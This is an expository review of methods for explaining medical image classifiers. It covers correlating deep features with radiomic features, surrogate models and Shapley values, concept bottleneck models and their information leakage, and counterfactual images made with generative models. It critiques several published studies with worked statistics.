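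In *Explaining Deep Features Using Radiologist-Defined Semantic Features and Traditional Quantitative Features*, Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2019) had earlier tried to name deep features with terms that radiologists use. They used CT scans of 185 patients with lung nodules, 58 of whom were later diagnosed with cancer. A radiologist described each nodule by 20 properties, such as lobulation (a wavy surface) and cavitation (air inside the nodule), and software measured 23 others. The deep features came from Vgg-S, a network trained on everyday photographs, and from a small network trained on nodules.

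The researchers tested the names by substitution. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict cancer from 13 of the radiologist's properties, and its accuracy was 83.78%. Then they replaced one property with the deep feature most correlated with it, and added the next most correlated features one at a time until the accuracy returned to 83.78% or they had used five. If the accuracy returned, they regarded the deep features as explained by that property. They repeated this with nine of the software's measures. In total, 12 properties and measures explained 26 deep features from Vgg-S and 12 from the small network.

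The test is easier to pass than it sounds because the deep features only had to recover a few cases. An accuracy of 83.78% is 155 correct cases out of 185, and leaving out one of the explanatory properties without replacing it reduced the number of correct cases by one to four. A random forest can gain or lose a few cases just because its trees were grown with different random choices. Substituting randomly chosen deep features and counting how often they pass would be a useful control, but Paul and colleagues do not report one.

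Two deep features of the small network are almost certainly misnamed "nodules in primary lobe". This name refers to whether the patient has other suspicious nodules in the same lobe, but the network received only a crop of the nodule itself. The correlations, both below 0.19, may be due to chance or to a visible property that is more common in patients with several nodules. Some deep features also have more than one name. For example, feature 3353 in Vgg-S stands for both the nodule's longest diameter and cavitation.

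Radiologists' terms have an advantage over many radiomic features because a radiologist can look in the scan for what they describe, such as a wavy surface. *Artificial intelligence-driven radiomics study in cancer* suggests turning such terms into measurements, as Choi and colleagues did for spiculation, the lines that radiate from the edge of some nodules. A deep feature matched with that measure would have a name that a radiologist could check against the scan.

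### Chance matches

The last layer of a standard ResNet50 has 2,048 deep features. Comparing them with 474 radiomic features gives 970,752 pairs. If no pair were related, testing each one at a significance level of 0.05 would still flag about 48,500 of them. Larger sets of radiomic features would produce more false positives. *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on CT radiomics reproducibility* extracts 2,264 radiomic features from each lung nodule, which would give 4.6 million pairs.

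A threshold for the correlation itself doesn't solve the problem, because chance correlations are larger in small samples. For 970,752 unrelated pairs, the approximate number of chance matches would be:

| Number of lesions | Correlation of at least 0.30 | Correlation of at least 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 37,000 | 3,000 |
| 115 | 550 | fewer than 1 |
| 237 | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.30 is therefore fairly strict with 237 lesions and nearly useless with 36. Chance matches can also look more convincing than they are, because many radiomic features are near duplicates of each other. A deep feature that matches one by chance will probably match its near duplicates too.

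The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. In their worked example, Paul and colleagues multiplied the p-values of the two Vgg-S features that replaced cavitation (4.9 × 10⁻⁸ and 7.1 × 10⁻⁷) by only 2. But to find such matches, they had searched 3,844 deep features for each of 22 properties and measures, a total of 84,568 comparisons. Multiplying by that number gives about 0.004 and 0.06, so only the first match remains significant at the 0.05 level.

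Some matches are weak. If 3,844 deep features were independent of each other and unrelated to a given property, the best of them would still typically have a correlation of about 0.27 with it by chance in 185 patients. The two deep features that replaced fibrosis around the nodule had lower correlations with it, 0.21 and 0.20. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that some of their matches were not significant, but argue that weak correlations can be informative together. Their best matches are much stronger. One of Laws' texture measures had a correlation of 0.77 with a Vgg-S feature, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

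Bonferroni correction is too strict when many features overlap, because it treats near duplicates as separate tests. A permutation test is better suited to this case. The researcher randomly reassigns each patient's radiomic measurements to another patient, recomputes all the correlations and records the largest, then repeats this 1,000 times. A correlation in the original data that exceeds 95% of these maxima is unlikely to be a chance result of testing many pairs. Repeating the analysis at a second hospital is another good check. But neither method can be used to determine whether a deep feature responds to energy or to lesion size, because its correlation with energy would be real in both cases.

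### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates a complex one. *Concept Tree* (2019) explains the procedure with TREPAN, a 1996 algorithm that fits a decision tree to a classifier's predictions. For an image classifier, the researcher measures properties such as brightness and border irregularity in many images, then fits a small tree or a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from these measurements. The surrogate is trained on the classifier's predictions, including the wrong ones, rather than on the true labels.

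The weights in a weighted sum can serve as the explanation, but they depend on the units of each property. Measuring a lesion's diameter in centimetres instead of millimetres makes its weight ten times as large. Shapley values avoid this because they express every contribution in units of the score. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. To compute them for an image, a program adds the properties one at a time and records how much each changes the expected score. A property's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

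Suppose a surrogate's expected melanoma score is 0.30 with no information about a lesion, 0.60 given only its colour, 0.50 given only its border, and 0.90 given both. Colour adds 0.30 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The border adds 0.20 or 0.30, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.90 and 0.30.

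Shapley values also divide the credit between two properties when either would be enough for a melanoma prediction. Altering one property at a time gives both zero credit in this case. To estimate the score when a property is unknown, programs often fill in values from other images, which can create impossible lesions, such as one with a large area and a tiny perimeter.

SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, can explain any model with measured inputs. SHAP values computed for a surrogate describe the surrogate, and they describe the original classifier only to the extent that the two models work alike.

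### Reporting the agreement with the original classifier

The usual measure of agreement, also called fidelity, is the share of images for which both models predict the same class:

agreement = (images with the same prediction) / (all images)

For continuous scores, researchers often report R², the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate reproduces. *Automated Testing of AI Models* (2021) computes the agreement on reserved test images, because a surrogate can memorise the images it was fitted to.

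A surrogate's diagnostic accuracy is not enough to show how closely it matches the network's predictions. Suppose that in a two-class task, the surrogate and the network each classify 80 of 100 lesions correctly. They agree on all 100 if they misclassify the same 20 lesions, but on only 60 if they have no errors in common.

The agreement between a surrogate and the classifier should also be compared with a baseline. If the classifier labels 90 of 100 lesions benign, a surrogate that labels every lesion benign agrees with it 90% of the time but explains nothing. A report should therefore give the agreement separately for each predicted class.

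*Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) gives an idea of how much agreement is realistic. It reports an average agreement of 89% for networks trained on tabular data so that small decision trees can imitate them. The paper describes the trees as trustworthy explanations in most cases, and argues that perfect agreement is undesirable because the network should be free to depart from the tree on difficult examples. This is a serious limitation for a clinician, because the tree would misstate about one prediction in nine, and those could well be the difficult cases she most wants explained.

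A larger tree can usually raise the agreement, but a tree with hundreds of branches is no longer readable. A local surrogate imitates the classifier only around one image, which is easier, but its explanation may not apply to other patients.

Even high agreement between a surrogate and a classifier doesn't show that they use the same properties. If irregular lesions nearly always have several colours, a surrogate based on the border can imitate a classifier that uses colour. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) mentions a stricter check, which compares the surrogate's Shapley values with the original model's. This is difficult for an image classifier because its inputs are pixels, while the surrogate's are properties such as border irregularity and colour. A researcher could instead alter the colour in the image and compare the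 change in the classifier's score with the change the surrogate predicts.

The names in readable rules can also mislead. *A novel explainable AI framework for medical image classification* (Ullah, Guzmán-Aroca and colleagues, 2025) builds decision trees and rules from 26 statistics, including the mean, skewness and entropy, computed from a network's deep features rather than from the pixels. A high mean in one of these rules therefore refers to high activations, and the image need not be bright.

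### Classifiers that use the measurements themselves

Some classifiers take measured properties as their input, so they don't need to imitate another model. In *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy*, Mihai and Groza (2025) trained a random forest to decide whether photographs of the retina are good enough for annotation. It uses five measurements of each photograph: brightness, blurriness, artefacts, entropy and the ratio of the peak intensity to the mean. It classified 86% of the test photographs correctly. Always answering "good" would have scored roughly 65%, based on the share of good photographs in the whole collection.

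The researchers used SHAP to explain the forest's predictions. High blurriness and low entropy moved the prediction towards "bad", as did very low or very high brightness. They could not determine how the peak-to-mean ratio affected predictions in general, although they cited it to explain one bad photograph. The Shapley values describe the forest that makes the decision, so there is no need to check whether it agrees with another model.

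But two of the five numbers come from a neural network. To measure blurriness, Mihai and Groza used CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, to compare each photograph with a sentence describing a blurry picture and one describing a sharp picture. An earlier version of the classifier used fixed formulas instead, including one for sharpness, and was 82% accurate. The newer version is more accurate, but nobody can check its blur score by hand.

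The artefact score's name can be misleading. CLIP compares the photograph with descriptions of a blurry retina with unclear landmarks and a sharp one with clear landmarks, so the score overlaps with blurriness. The paper sometimes calls this score "absence of artifacts" and concludes that bad images have no artefacts, but according to the descriptions, a high score means the image is blurry and its landmarks are unclear.

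Whether measured properties can replace a network depends on the task. Prinzi and colleagues found that radiomic classifiers were clearly worse than networks, but *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Activation Maps with Hand-crafted Radiomics Features* (2025) found the opposite when predicting whether children's brain tumours would progress after radiotherapy. A network given radiomic features had an average accuracy of 85–92%, depending on the type of MRI, while a convolutional network given the images reached 70–83%. *Integration of Radiomics and Tumor Biomarkers in Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2023) combines radiomic features with predicted clinical findings and reports results for lung nodules that equal or exceed those of convolutional networks. When a model built on measured properties is at least as accurate, there is less reason to use a convolutional network and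 explain it afterwards.

### Networks trained on filtered images

In *Improving deep learning explainability by elucidating texture-based learning patterns*, Abdullah, Billah and colleagues (2026) filtered medical images with Laws' masks and trained new networks on the filtered images, whereas correlations and surrogates leave the images unchanged. The study concerns segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to a lesion, so it does not directly show how classifiers choose a diagnosis.

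The study used mammograms, photographs of skin lesions and endoscopic images of polyps, each in an original and a contrast-enhanced version. For each of these six datasets, it trained six network architectures on the unfiltered images and on nine filtered versions. It measured performance by overlap, which is the area that both the network and the expert marked, divided by the area that at least one of them marked.

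The Level-Edge filter, which averages in one direction and detects changes in the other, was among the best three filters in 35 of the 36 combinations of architecture and dataset. Random rankings of nine filters would put it there about 12 times. Compared with the unfiltered images, the results varied. These are some of the overlaps for images without contrast enhancement:

| Images | Architecture | Unfiltered | Level-Edge |
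|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | DeepLabv3 | 0.870 | 0.826 |
| Mammograms | LinkNet | 0.815 | 0.622 |
| Mammograms | HRNet | 0.646 | 0.668 |
| Skin lesions | DeepLabv3 | 0.890 | 0.889 |
| Polyps | U-Net | 0.720 | 0.583 |

Abdullah and colleagues describe the performance as comparable and conclude that networks inherently rely on texture. Performance is comparable on skin lesions, but not for LinkNet on mammograms or U-Net on polyps. Even where the overlaps are equal, they don't show that the original network relies on texture. As with Silva and Comin's vessel patches, success after retraining shows only that the altered images contain enough information for a new network to learn the task. The researchers could have tested the original network by removing the Level-Edge pattern from the images and running the network on them without retraining.

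The filter also probably does not isolate texture. A Level-Edge mask responds strongly where a dark lesion meets lighter skin, so the filtered image still shows much of the lesion's outline. Since the task is to find that outline, the good results may depend little on fine, repeated patterns.

The study also identifies autocorrelation, a co-occurrence measure, as the most important descriptor of what the networks learned, and interprets it as a sign of repetitive patterns and uniformity. In its usual form, autocorrelation multiplies the two grey levels in each pair of pixels and averages the products. A patch with a uniform grey level of 10 therefore has an autocorrelation of 100, and one with a uniform grey level of 20 has 400. Neither patch has any texture, so the measure may largely reflect brightness.

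As further evidence, Abdullah and colleagues compared the feature maps of networks trained on filtered and unfiltered images. Level-Edge was among the three filters with the highest average cosine similarity across layers in 34 of 36 cases. But for five of the six architectures, even the highest similarities were only about 0.3 to 0.5, and unrelated feature maps can have a similarity near 0.3. Activations are never negative after ReLU, so the similarity is usually positive. If the activations are normally distributed around zero before ReLU, the expected similarity between unrelated maps is 1/π, or about 0.32.

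HRNet's similarities were higher, between 0.67 and 0.70, but they hardly depended on the filter. On the original mammograms, the similarity was 0.666 with the Ripple-Ripple filter and 0.665 with Level-Edge, although the two filters detect very different patterns. Judging whether 0.4 is high or low would require comparing two networks trained separately on the same unfiltered images, to show how much similarity to expect when the input is identical.

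## Classifiers that decide through named properties

A concept bottleneck model first predicts how strongly each named property is present in the image, then derives the class from these predictions alone, so it needs no surrogate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and described a simple way to build one. They shrink one layer of an ordinary network to one activation per property, and train each activation to match people's labels for that property.

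### From concept scores to a diagnosis

The model has two parts. A neural network g turns the image x into a list of concept scores ĉ, and a simpler function f turns these into a class score s:

ĉ = g(x)

s = f(ĉ)

Suppose a skin-lesion model has three concepts with scores from 0 to 1, and f is a weighted sum with a constant of −4. For one photograph, the calculation might be:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
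|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven colour | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Irregular border | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Atypical pigment network | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |

The contributions add up to 5.4, so s is 1.4. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts this into a melanoma probability of 80%. A dermatologist who knows that the darker brown comes from an ointment can set the colour score to 0 without editing the photograph or retraining the network. This lowers s to −2.2 and the probability to 10%, which changes the diagnosis to "benign".

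The design makes the class depend only on the scores, so two photographs with the same three scores get the same diagnosis, whatever else they show. The contributions describe the second step exactly. However, the score called "uneven colour" may measure something else, because training g only encourages the scores to match the labels.

### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the model:

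- In separate training, g learns to predict the concept labels from images, and f learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only after training.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g predicts, so it can adapt to errors in them.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising (class error) + λ × (sum of concept errors).

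The number λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ near zero, the result is an ordinary classifier whose middle layer need not match the concepts. With a very large λ, joint training resembles sequential training.

The researchers tested all three methods on 36,369 knee X-rays. The models predicted the severity of osteoarthritis, on a scale from 0 to 3, through ten concepts that radiologists had rated, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The root mean square error was 0.435 with separate training and 0.418 with the other two methods, compared with 0.441 for an unrestricted network. On photographs of 200 bird species, however, the bottleneck reduced accuracy. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of the birds and the other two about 24%, compared with 17.5% for an unrestricted network.

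The knee task suits the design unusually well because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that a model given the true values of all ten concepts had an error of only 0.16. Most of the error in grading from X-rays therefore comes from predicting the concepts. The design could do worse on a disease with a less complete list of signs.

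Training the network on the concepts from the start also reduced concept error. When Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to find the same concepts in an ordinary network after training, the average concept error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 in the bottleneck models.

The researchers simulated a user's corrections by replacing predicted scores with the radiologists' ratings. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The separately trained model did best when all ten concepts were corrected, because its second part had learned from true values. In a joint model with a λ of 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error. The corrections always matched the dataset's ratings, so the experiment does not show whether a radiologist would notice which score is wrong.

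A bottleneck can also make a shortcut harder to learn. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background and changed the pairing for the test. The unrestricted network misclassified 63% of the test birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48–50%. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wing" appeared on many backgrounds during training and was less closely tied to any one background than each species was.

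### Expert ratings and measured features

ConRad, the lung-nodule model in *Integration of Radiomics and Tumor Biomarkers in Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, obtains its concepts in two ways. A network predicts eight properties that radiologists had rated on CT scans, including lobulation, texture and diameter. Fixed formulas compute another 107 radiomic features from the outlined nodule. The researchers trained five types of classifier on these numbers to label 854 nodules as benign or malignant. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 88.1% to 89.7%, compared with 89.1% for a network not restricted to these features. The best ConRad classifier classified about five more nodules correctly than that network, a difference too small to matter.

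The most accurate version is harder to read than a weighted sum because it does not give each concept a single weight. The weighted sum reached 89.6% using only 12 of the numbers, after a training penalty called the Lasso set the other weights to zero. Five of the 12 were predicted ratings and seven were radiomic features.

These accuracies probably overstate how well ConRad would detect cancer. The labels "benign" and "malignant" came from radiologists' ratings of how suspicious each nodule looked, and the researchers discarded nodules with intermediate ratings. The same group of radiologists also rated lobulation and texture, so the concepts may predict the radiologists' suspicion better than they would predict biopsy results.

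The paper suggests that a clinician could correct a wrongly predicted diameter and get an updated diagnosis. But the radiomic features also describe the nodule's size, and the researchers removed the predicted diameter from classifiers that this overlap would have made unstable. To correct the size in those classifiers, the clinician would have to redraw the nodule's outline, which would change many other features.

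### Concepts proposed by language models

Few medical datasets contain ratings like these. A common substitute is to have a large language model list concepts for each diagnosis and a vision-language model such as CLIP score how well each concept fits an image. The lists can include unsuitable concepts. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found "warm to the touch" among the concepts proposed for skin lesions, although a photograph cannot show warmth.

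Other methods find concepts in CLIP's activations first and name them afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) chooses the names from a large vocabulary. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) generates them with a multimodal language model, then discards concepts that a language model rates as invisible, uninformative or likely shortcuts, such as descriptions of the background. Discarding a shortcut removes it from the list of concepts, but another concept's score could still carry the same information.

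### Concepts extracted from the classifier

De Santis and colleagues, working at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, extract the concepts from an ordinary classifier that has already learned the task:

1. Record the classifier's activations a for every training image.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on them. This small network converts a into a new list h and reconstructs a from it, with a penalty that keeps most entries of h at zero for any one image. Each entry of h is a candidate concept.
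3. For each entry, show the multimodal language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that do not. GPT-4.1 proposes a name.
4. Have GPT-4.1 mark whether the named concept is present in up to about 1,000 images.
5. Train a new layer to predict these labels from a, and a weighted sum to predict the class from the resulting scores.

The last two steps are there because a name is only a guess about what activates an entry. Training on labels ties each score more closely to its name, at least as GPT-4.1 applies that name.

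To keep explanations short, the researchers set most weights to zero. They count how many concepts are needed to account for at least 95% of a class score, using the absolute value of each contribution. If the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 0.7 and 0.3, the first three add up to 9 out of 10 and the first four to 9.7, so the count is four. In the paper, the average count over images and classes is five, so a single prediction can use more, but an Engineers Ireland news report on the method describes five as the limit per prediction.

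The table gives accuracy on dermatoscope photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. The second column gives the mean accuracy of six versions, whose explanations use 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 concepts on average.

| Source of the concepts | 5 concepts | 5 to 30 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, scored with CLIP | 61.4% | 67.6% |
| Language model, labelled by an object detector | 64.6% | 72.6% |
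| CLIP's activations | 43.9% | 56.1% |
| The classifier's own activations | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| No bottleneck | 79.4% | 79.4% |

The new method beats the other bottleneck models, but with five concepts it makes about 100 more errors than the unrestricted classifier on roughly 1,500 test images. Naming and labelling the skin-lesion model's 73 concepts cost about 12 dollars at the prices in the paper.

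In one case, the model wrongly predicted basal cell carcinoma, mostly because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero corrected the diagnosis.

Some of the names are doubtful. Several concepts that favoured "mole" referred to skin tone, and De Santis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting around the lesions. But Reimers and colleagues had found that two other skin-lesion classifiers used skin colour, so the names could also be right and this classifier could be using skin tone as a shortcut.

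### Concepts without labels

*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) uses no concept labels. Its model learns 12 concepts from each of 12 layers of a pretrained vision network, 144 in all. It scores each concept's presence from 0 to 1 and multiplies that score by a weight to get the concept's evidence for a class. Since 144 contributions are too many for a person to weigh up, the model also learns to group them into a few axes, each contrasting two groups of diagnoses.

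The grouping loses no information. Suppose three axes contribute 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5 to the score for benign keratosis, and 1.2, 1.4 and 0.5 to the score for actinic keratosis, a precancerous lesion. The differences are 1.8, −0.4 and 0. Apart from a constant for each class, their sum of 1.4 is exactly the lead of benign keratosis over actinic keratosis, and only the first axis contributes to that lead.

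A medical vision-language model then names the two ends of each axis. It compares images from opposite ends that share a diagnosis, so that a term isn't chosen just because it fits one disease better. Huang and colleagues keep a term only if the difference also appears in validation images.

Across five medical datasets, DDxBasis was on average 12 percentage points better than a linear classifier on the last layer of the same pretrained network. Specialised models were still 1.0–3.1 points better than DDxBasis on chest X-rays. When the researchers planted a shortcut in the training images, a single axis captured it. Removing that axis raised accuracy by about 20 points on images where the shortcut was misleading.

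### How a score can carry hidden information

Suppose every lesion in a dataset has uneven colour, but g gives melanomas a colour score of 0.9 and moles a score of 0.6. Every score is correct when rounded to 0 or 1, yet f can tell the two diagnoses apart from the colour score alone. The gap between 0.6 and 0.9 must come from something else, such as the size of the lesion, a problem researchers call leakage. It makes the explanation "melanoma, because of uneven colour" incomplete.

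Leakage also makes corrections unsafe. If a dermatologist sees that a mole's colour is clearly uneven and raises the score from 0.6 to 1, she pushes the prediction towards melanoma, even though her correction was right.

Leakage is likely when the concepts leave out something the task requires. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment based on concepts visible in a biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the biopsy image contains any sign of spread, training rewards the model for encoding it in the score for grade.

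### Experiments that exposed leakage

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a task in which the concepts were useless. The model had to tell odd from even handwritten digits through two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the dataset contained no fours or fives, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". The model reached 69% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

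They had trained it sequentially, so g had never received the odd and even labels. The scores were still informative because they reflect how much each image resembles a 4 or a 5. A 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, and f can use such differences.

In a second experiment, the label depended on three independent concepts, and the model had to predict whether at least two were present. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a jointly trained model only two of the concepts. Its AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, was 0.999. The best possible AUC given only the true values of those two concepts is 0.875, so the model must have passed information about the third concept through the other two scores.

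Margeloiu and colleagues found the same effect in the knee X-rays by training models with a single concept. The joint model's error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, while predicting from the concept's true value gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80. Using all ten concepts lowered the joint model's error only slightly, to 0.42, so the bottleneck hardly restricted the model.

Separately trained models also did slightly better than the true value for some concepts, for instance 0.65 against 0.70. Their f had learned only from true ratings, so the advantage must come from the predicted scores. These scores can fall between two ratings, which may reduce large errors in the grade. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence of hidden information than the large gap in the joint models.

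They also drew heatmaps for individual concepts in bird photographs. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg, even in separately trained models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that models could predict a property of a body part even when the part was not visible. Heatmaps are uncertain evidence, but the labels could explain these results, because Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same concept labels. A network that recognises the species can therefore infer the leg colour without looking at the leg.

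The problem seen with birds also occurs with chest X-rays. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), models trained with the same concept labels for every image in a class had very similar heatmaps for all concepts.

### Newer measurements

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, the amount of information, in bits, that one quantity carries about another. In one of their artificial tasks, an image is positive if at least one of two concepts is present. If each concept appears independently in half the images, the first concept's true value carries about 0.31 bits about the class. A score for that concept that determined the class completely would carry about 0.81 bits, and the excess of 0.5 bits would be leakage. They also measure how much information each score carries about the other concepts. Both measures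 were better than earlier measures of leakage at predicting how well models responded to corrections.

De Santis and colleagues use a more intuitive test, replacing the concept names with random words. On bird photographs, an earlier method using only one or two random words per prediction was nearly as accurate as an unrestricted classifier. That method had labelled each concept only in images of the species assigned to it, so learning a concept was almost the same as learning a species. Once the researchers had every image labelled for every concept, accuracy fell sharply, and real concepts did only slightly better than random words.

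The paper's own method clearly beat random words with three to five concepts per prediction, but not with ten or more. The paper reports this test only for birds. If the same is true of skin lesions, the 72.8% in the table is more meaningful than the 75.5%, because most of the versions behind the 75.5% use ten or more concepts.

Random words can work because their scores are computed from the network's activations. If the score for "teapot" is a₁ + a₂ and the score for "Tuesday" is a₁ − a₂, half their sum is a₁. With as many words as activations, f can usually recover every activation and classify as if there were no bottleneck. The skin-lesion model has far fewer concepts than activations, so it can't recover them all, but it needs much less information to tell seven diagnoses apart.

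### Ways to reduce leakage

The most direct remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. The scores of 0.6 and 0.9 for uneven colour then both become 1. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding lowered accuracy on artificial tasks to about 50%, as it should when the concepts are uninformative. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes lower accuracy as a drawback of rounding.

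Rounding works best with separate training. In a sequential model, f can still learn from g's systematic errors, such as predicting uneven colour whenever a lesion is hairy. Parisini and colleagues regard models with separate training and binary scores as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious because they found that even a modest number of meaningless binary concepts captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits.

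A softer remedy is to treat each score as the probability that a property is present, draw many random sets of yes-or-no values from these probabilities, and average the resulting predictions. Suppose f gives a melanoma probability of 0.8 if uneven colour is present and 0.1 if it is absent. A colour score of 0.6 then gives an average prediction of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, and a score of 0.9 gives 0.73. The score still affects the prediction, but only as a degree of certainty that the colour is uneven.

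Other remedies address the causes, of which Parisini and colleagues identify four: missing concepts, too little weight on the concept labels during training, a second part that cannot represent the true relation between concepts and class, and concept representations with too much capacity. The last applies to concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector of numbers instead of one score. These models often match the accuracy of unrestricted networks, but Parisini and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra information in the vectors.

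Some researchers deliberately allow the extra information. *ConceptM3oE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that classifies brain tumours from microscope slides through concepts such as necrosis (dead tissue). The model adds a residual to each concept's vector, and this residual carries image information that bypasses the readable score. With small training sets, the model's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 66.7%, compared with 56.4% for models without concepts. Learning the concepts was therefore useful even without a strict bottleneck. But if a pathologist lowers the necrosis score from 0.9 to 0.1, the residual stays the same, and the diagnosis can still depend on the information in it.

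## Disease signs and scanner traces in medical classifiers

An explanation that correctly names the image property behind a prediction can still leave a doctor unable to judge the classifier. For example, it may tell her that a lesion's dark colour raised its melanoma score. The lesion may look dark because it contains more pigment, which can be a sign of melanoma, or because the patient has dark skin or the room was dim. The explanation is the same in all three cases, but the classifier responded to a possible sign of disease only in the first.

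A single pixel value is not enough to distinguish these causes. A camera's raw value is roughly the intensity of the light falling on the skin multiplied by the fraction the skin reflects. A lesion that reflects 30% of light with an intensity of 200 gives a value of 60, and so does one that reflects 60% of light with an intensity of 100. Dividing the lesion's value by that of the surrounding skin cancels out the light intensity, but the ratio depends on the patient's skin tone.

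Other medical images have similar problems. Unusually dark nuclei on a tissue slide can be a sign of cancer, but more dye also darkens nuclei. In a chest X-ray, pneumonia makes part of the lung look lighter, but so can a different exposure or display window. Strong JPEG compression removes fine detail and can leave a faint grid of 8 × 8 pixel blocks, which changes the image's texture without any change in the tissue.

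These differences become shortcuts when they correlate with the diagnosis. Suppose 60% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, but only 10% of those from another. If both hospitals supply equally many images, a network can be right 75% of the time by recognising the first hospital's scanner and labelling all its images "pneumonia" and all the others "healthy". According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, some networks that predicted COVID-19 or pneumonia had in fact learned where the images came from.

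### How to make a counterfactual image

A counterfactual image is an altered version of an image, made to show what change would alter the classifier's prediction. Researchers usually make one with a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling its training data. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. Encode the image as a list of numbers, called its code.
2. Change the code slightly, decode it into a new image and run the classifier on that image.
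3. Repeat the second step until the prediction changes.
4. Ask experts to compare the images and name the visible differences.

An experimenter making a simple alteration, such as shifting the hue, has to choose the property in advance. A search guided by the classifier's output can reveal a property nobody had thought of, but someone then has to work out what changed.

Many of these generative models are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two networks. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training pushes the generator to make images that the discriminator classifies as real.

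### Handwritten digits with known properties

Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference*, tested such methods on Morpho-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Image-processing software had set each digit's thickness, intensity and slant by known rules, one of which gave thicker lines a higher intensity.

To change a property of a digit, the researchers compute

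x′ = G(E(x, a), a′)

Here x is the image and a lists its properties. The encoder E produces a code for everything else, such as the writing style, and the generator G draws a digit in that style with the new properties a′. For example, G can give a 6 a stronger slant while keeping the handwriting style.

They can also search for the point where the predicted class changes. To turn a 1 into a 2, they mix the generator's representations of the two labels, weighting the 2 by α and the 1 by 1 − α. They try a grid of 100 values and keep the smallest α for which the classifier predicts 2. This method requires only the classifier's predictions, so it works without access to the network's internals.

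Slant and thickness influenced the classifier more than intensity did. When a 6 slanted strongly one way, the classifier had more trouble distinguishing it from 0, 2 and 8. When it slanted the other way, the classifier had more trouble distinguishing it from 4, 5 and 8. In the example shown for intensity, changing it did not alter the class scores. To rank the properties, the researchers generated four digits in random styles for each set of property values, averaged the classifier's outputs and computed Shapley values from the averages. Four digits are a small sample, but two different generators produced a similar ranking.

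The experiment also shows that the effect of one property can be mistaken for the effect of another. When the researchers made the lines thicker, the classifier needed a smaller part of the digit to recognise it, and the same happened when they raised only the intensity. Taylor-Melanson and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to intensity, which rises with thickness. They could recognise this because they knew the rule that linked the two properties, whereas researchers who study skin photographs or X-rays rarely know all such links.

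### Five skin-lesion classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that separate melanomas from similar-looking harmless lesions. They published the study as a preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (May 2023), and in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, are smartphone apps. DeepDerm and ModelDerm come from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC is a smaller imitation of a 2020 competition winner. None performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs that were new to all five.

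For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on dermatoscope images and another on ordinary photographs. The generator G takes an image x and a target c between 0 and 9, which stands for a classifier output of c/10 + 0.05. Training encourages it to meet three conditions:

- G(x, c) looks like a real photograph.
- The classifier's output for G(x, c) is close to the target.
- The generator can recover the original, so G(G(x, c), c₀) ≈ x, where c₀ stands for the original output.

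A lesion image with a melanoma score of 0.83 has a c₀ of 8. If the target is 1, the altered image should score about 0.15, and running it through the generator again with a target of 8 should restore the original.

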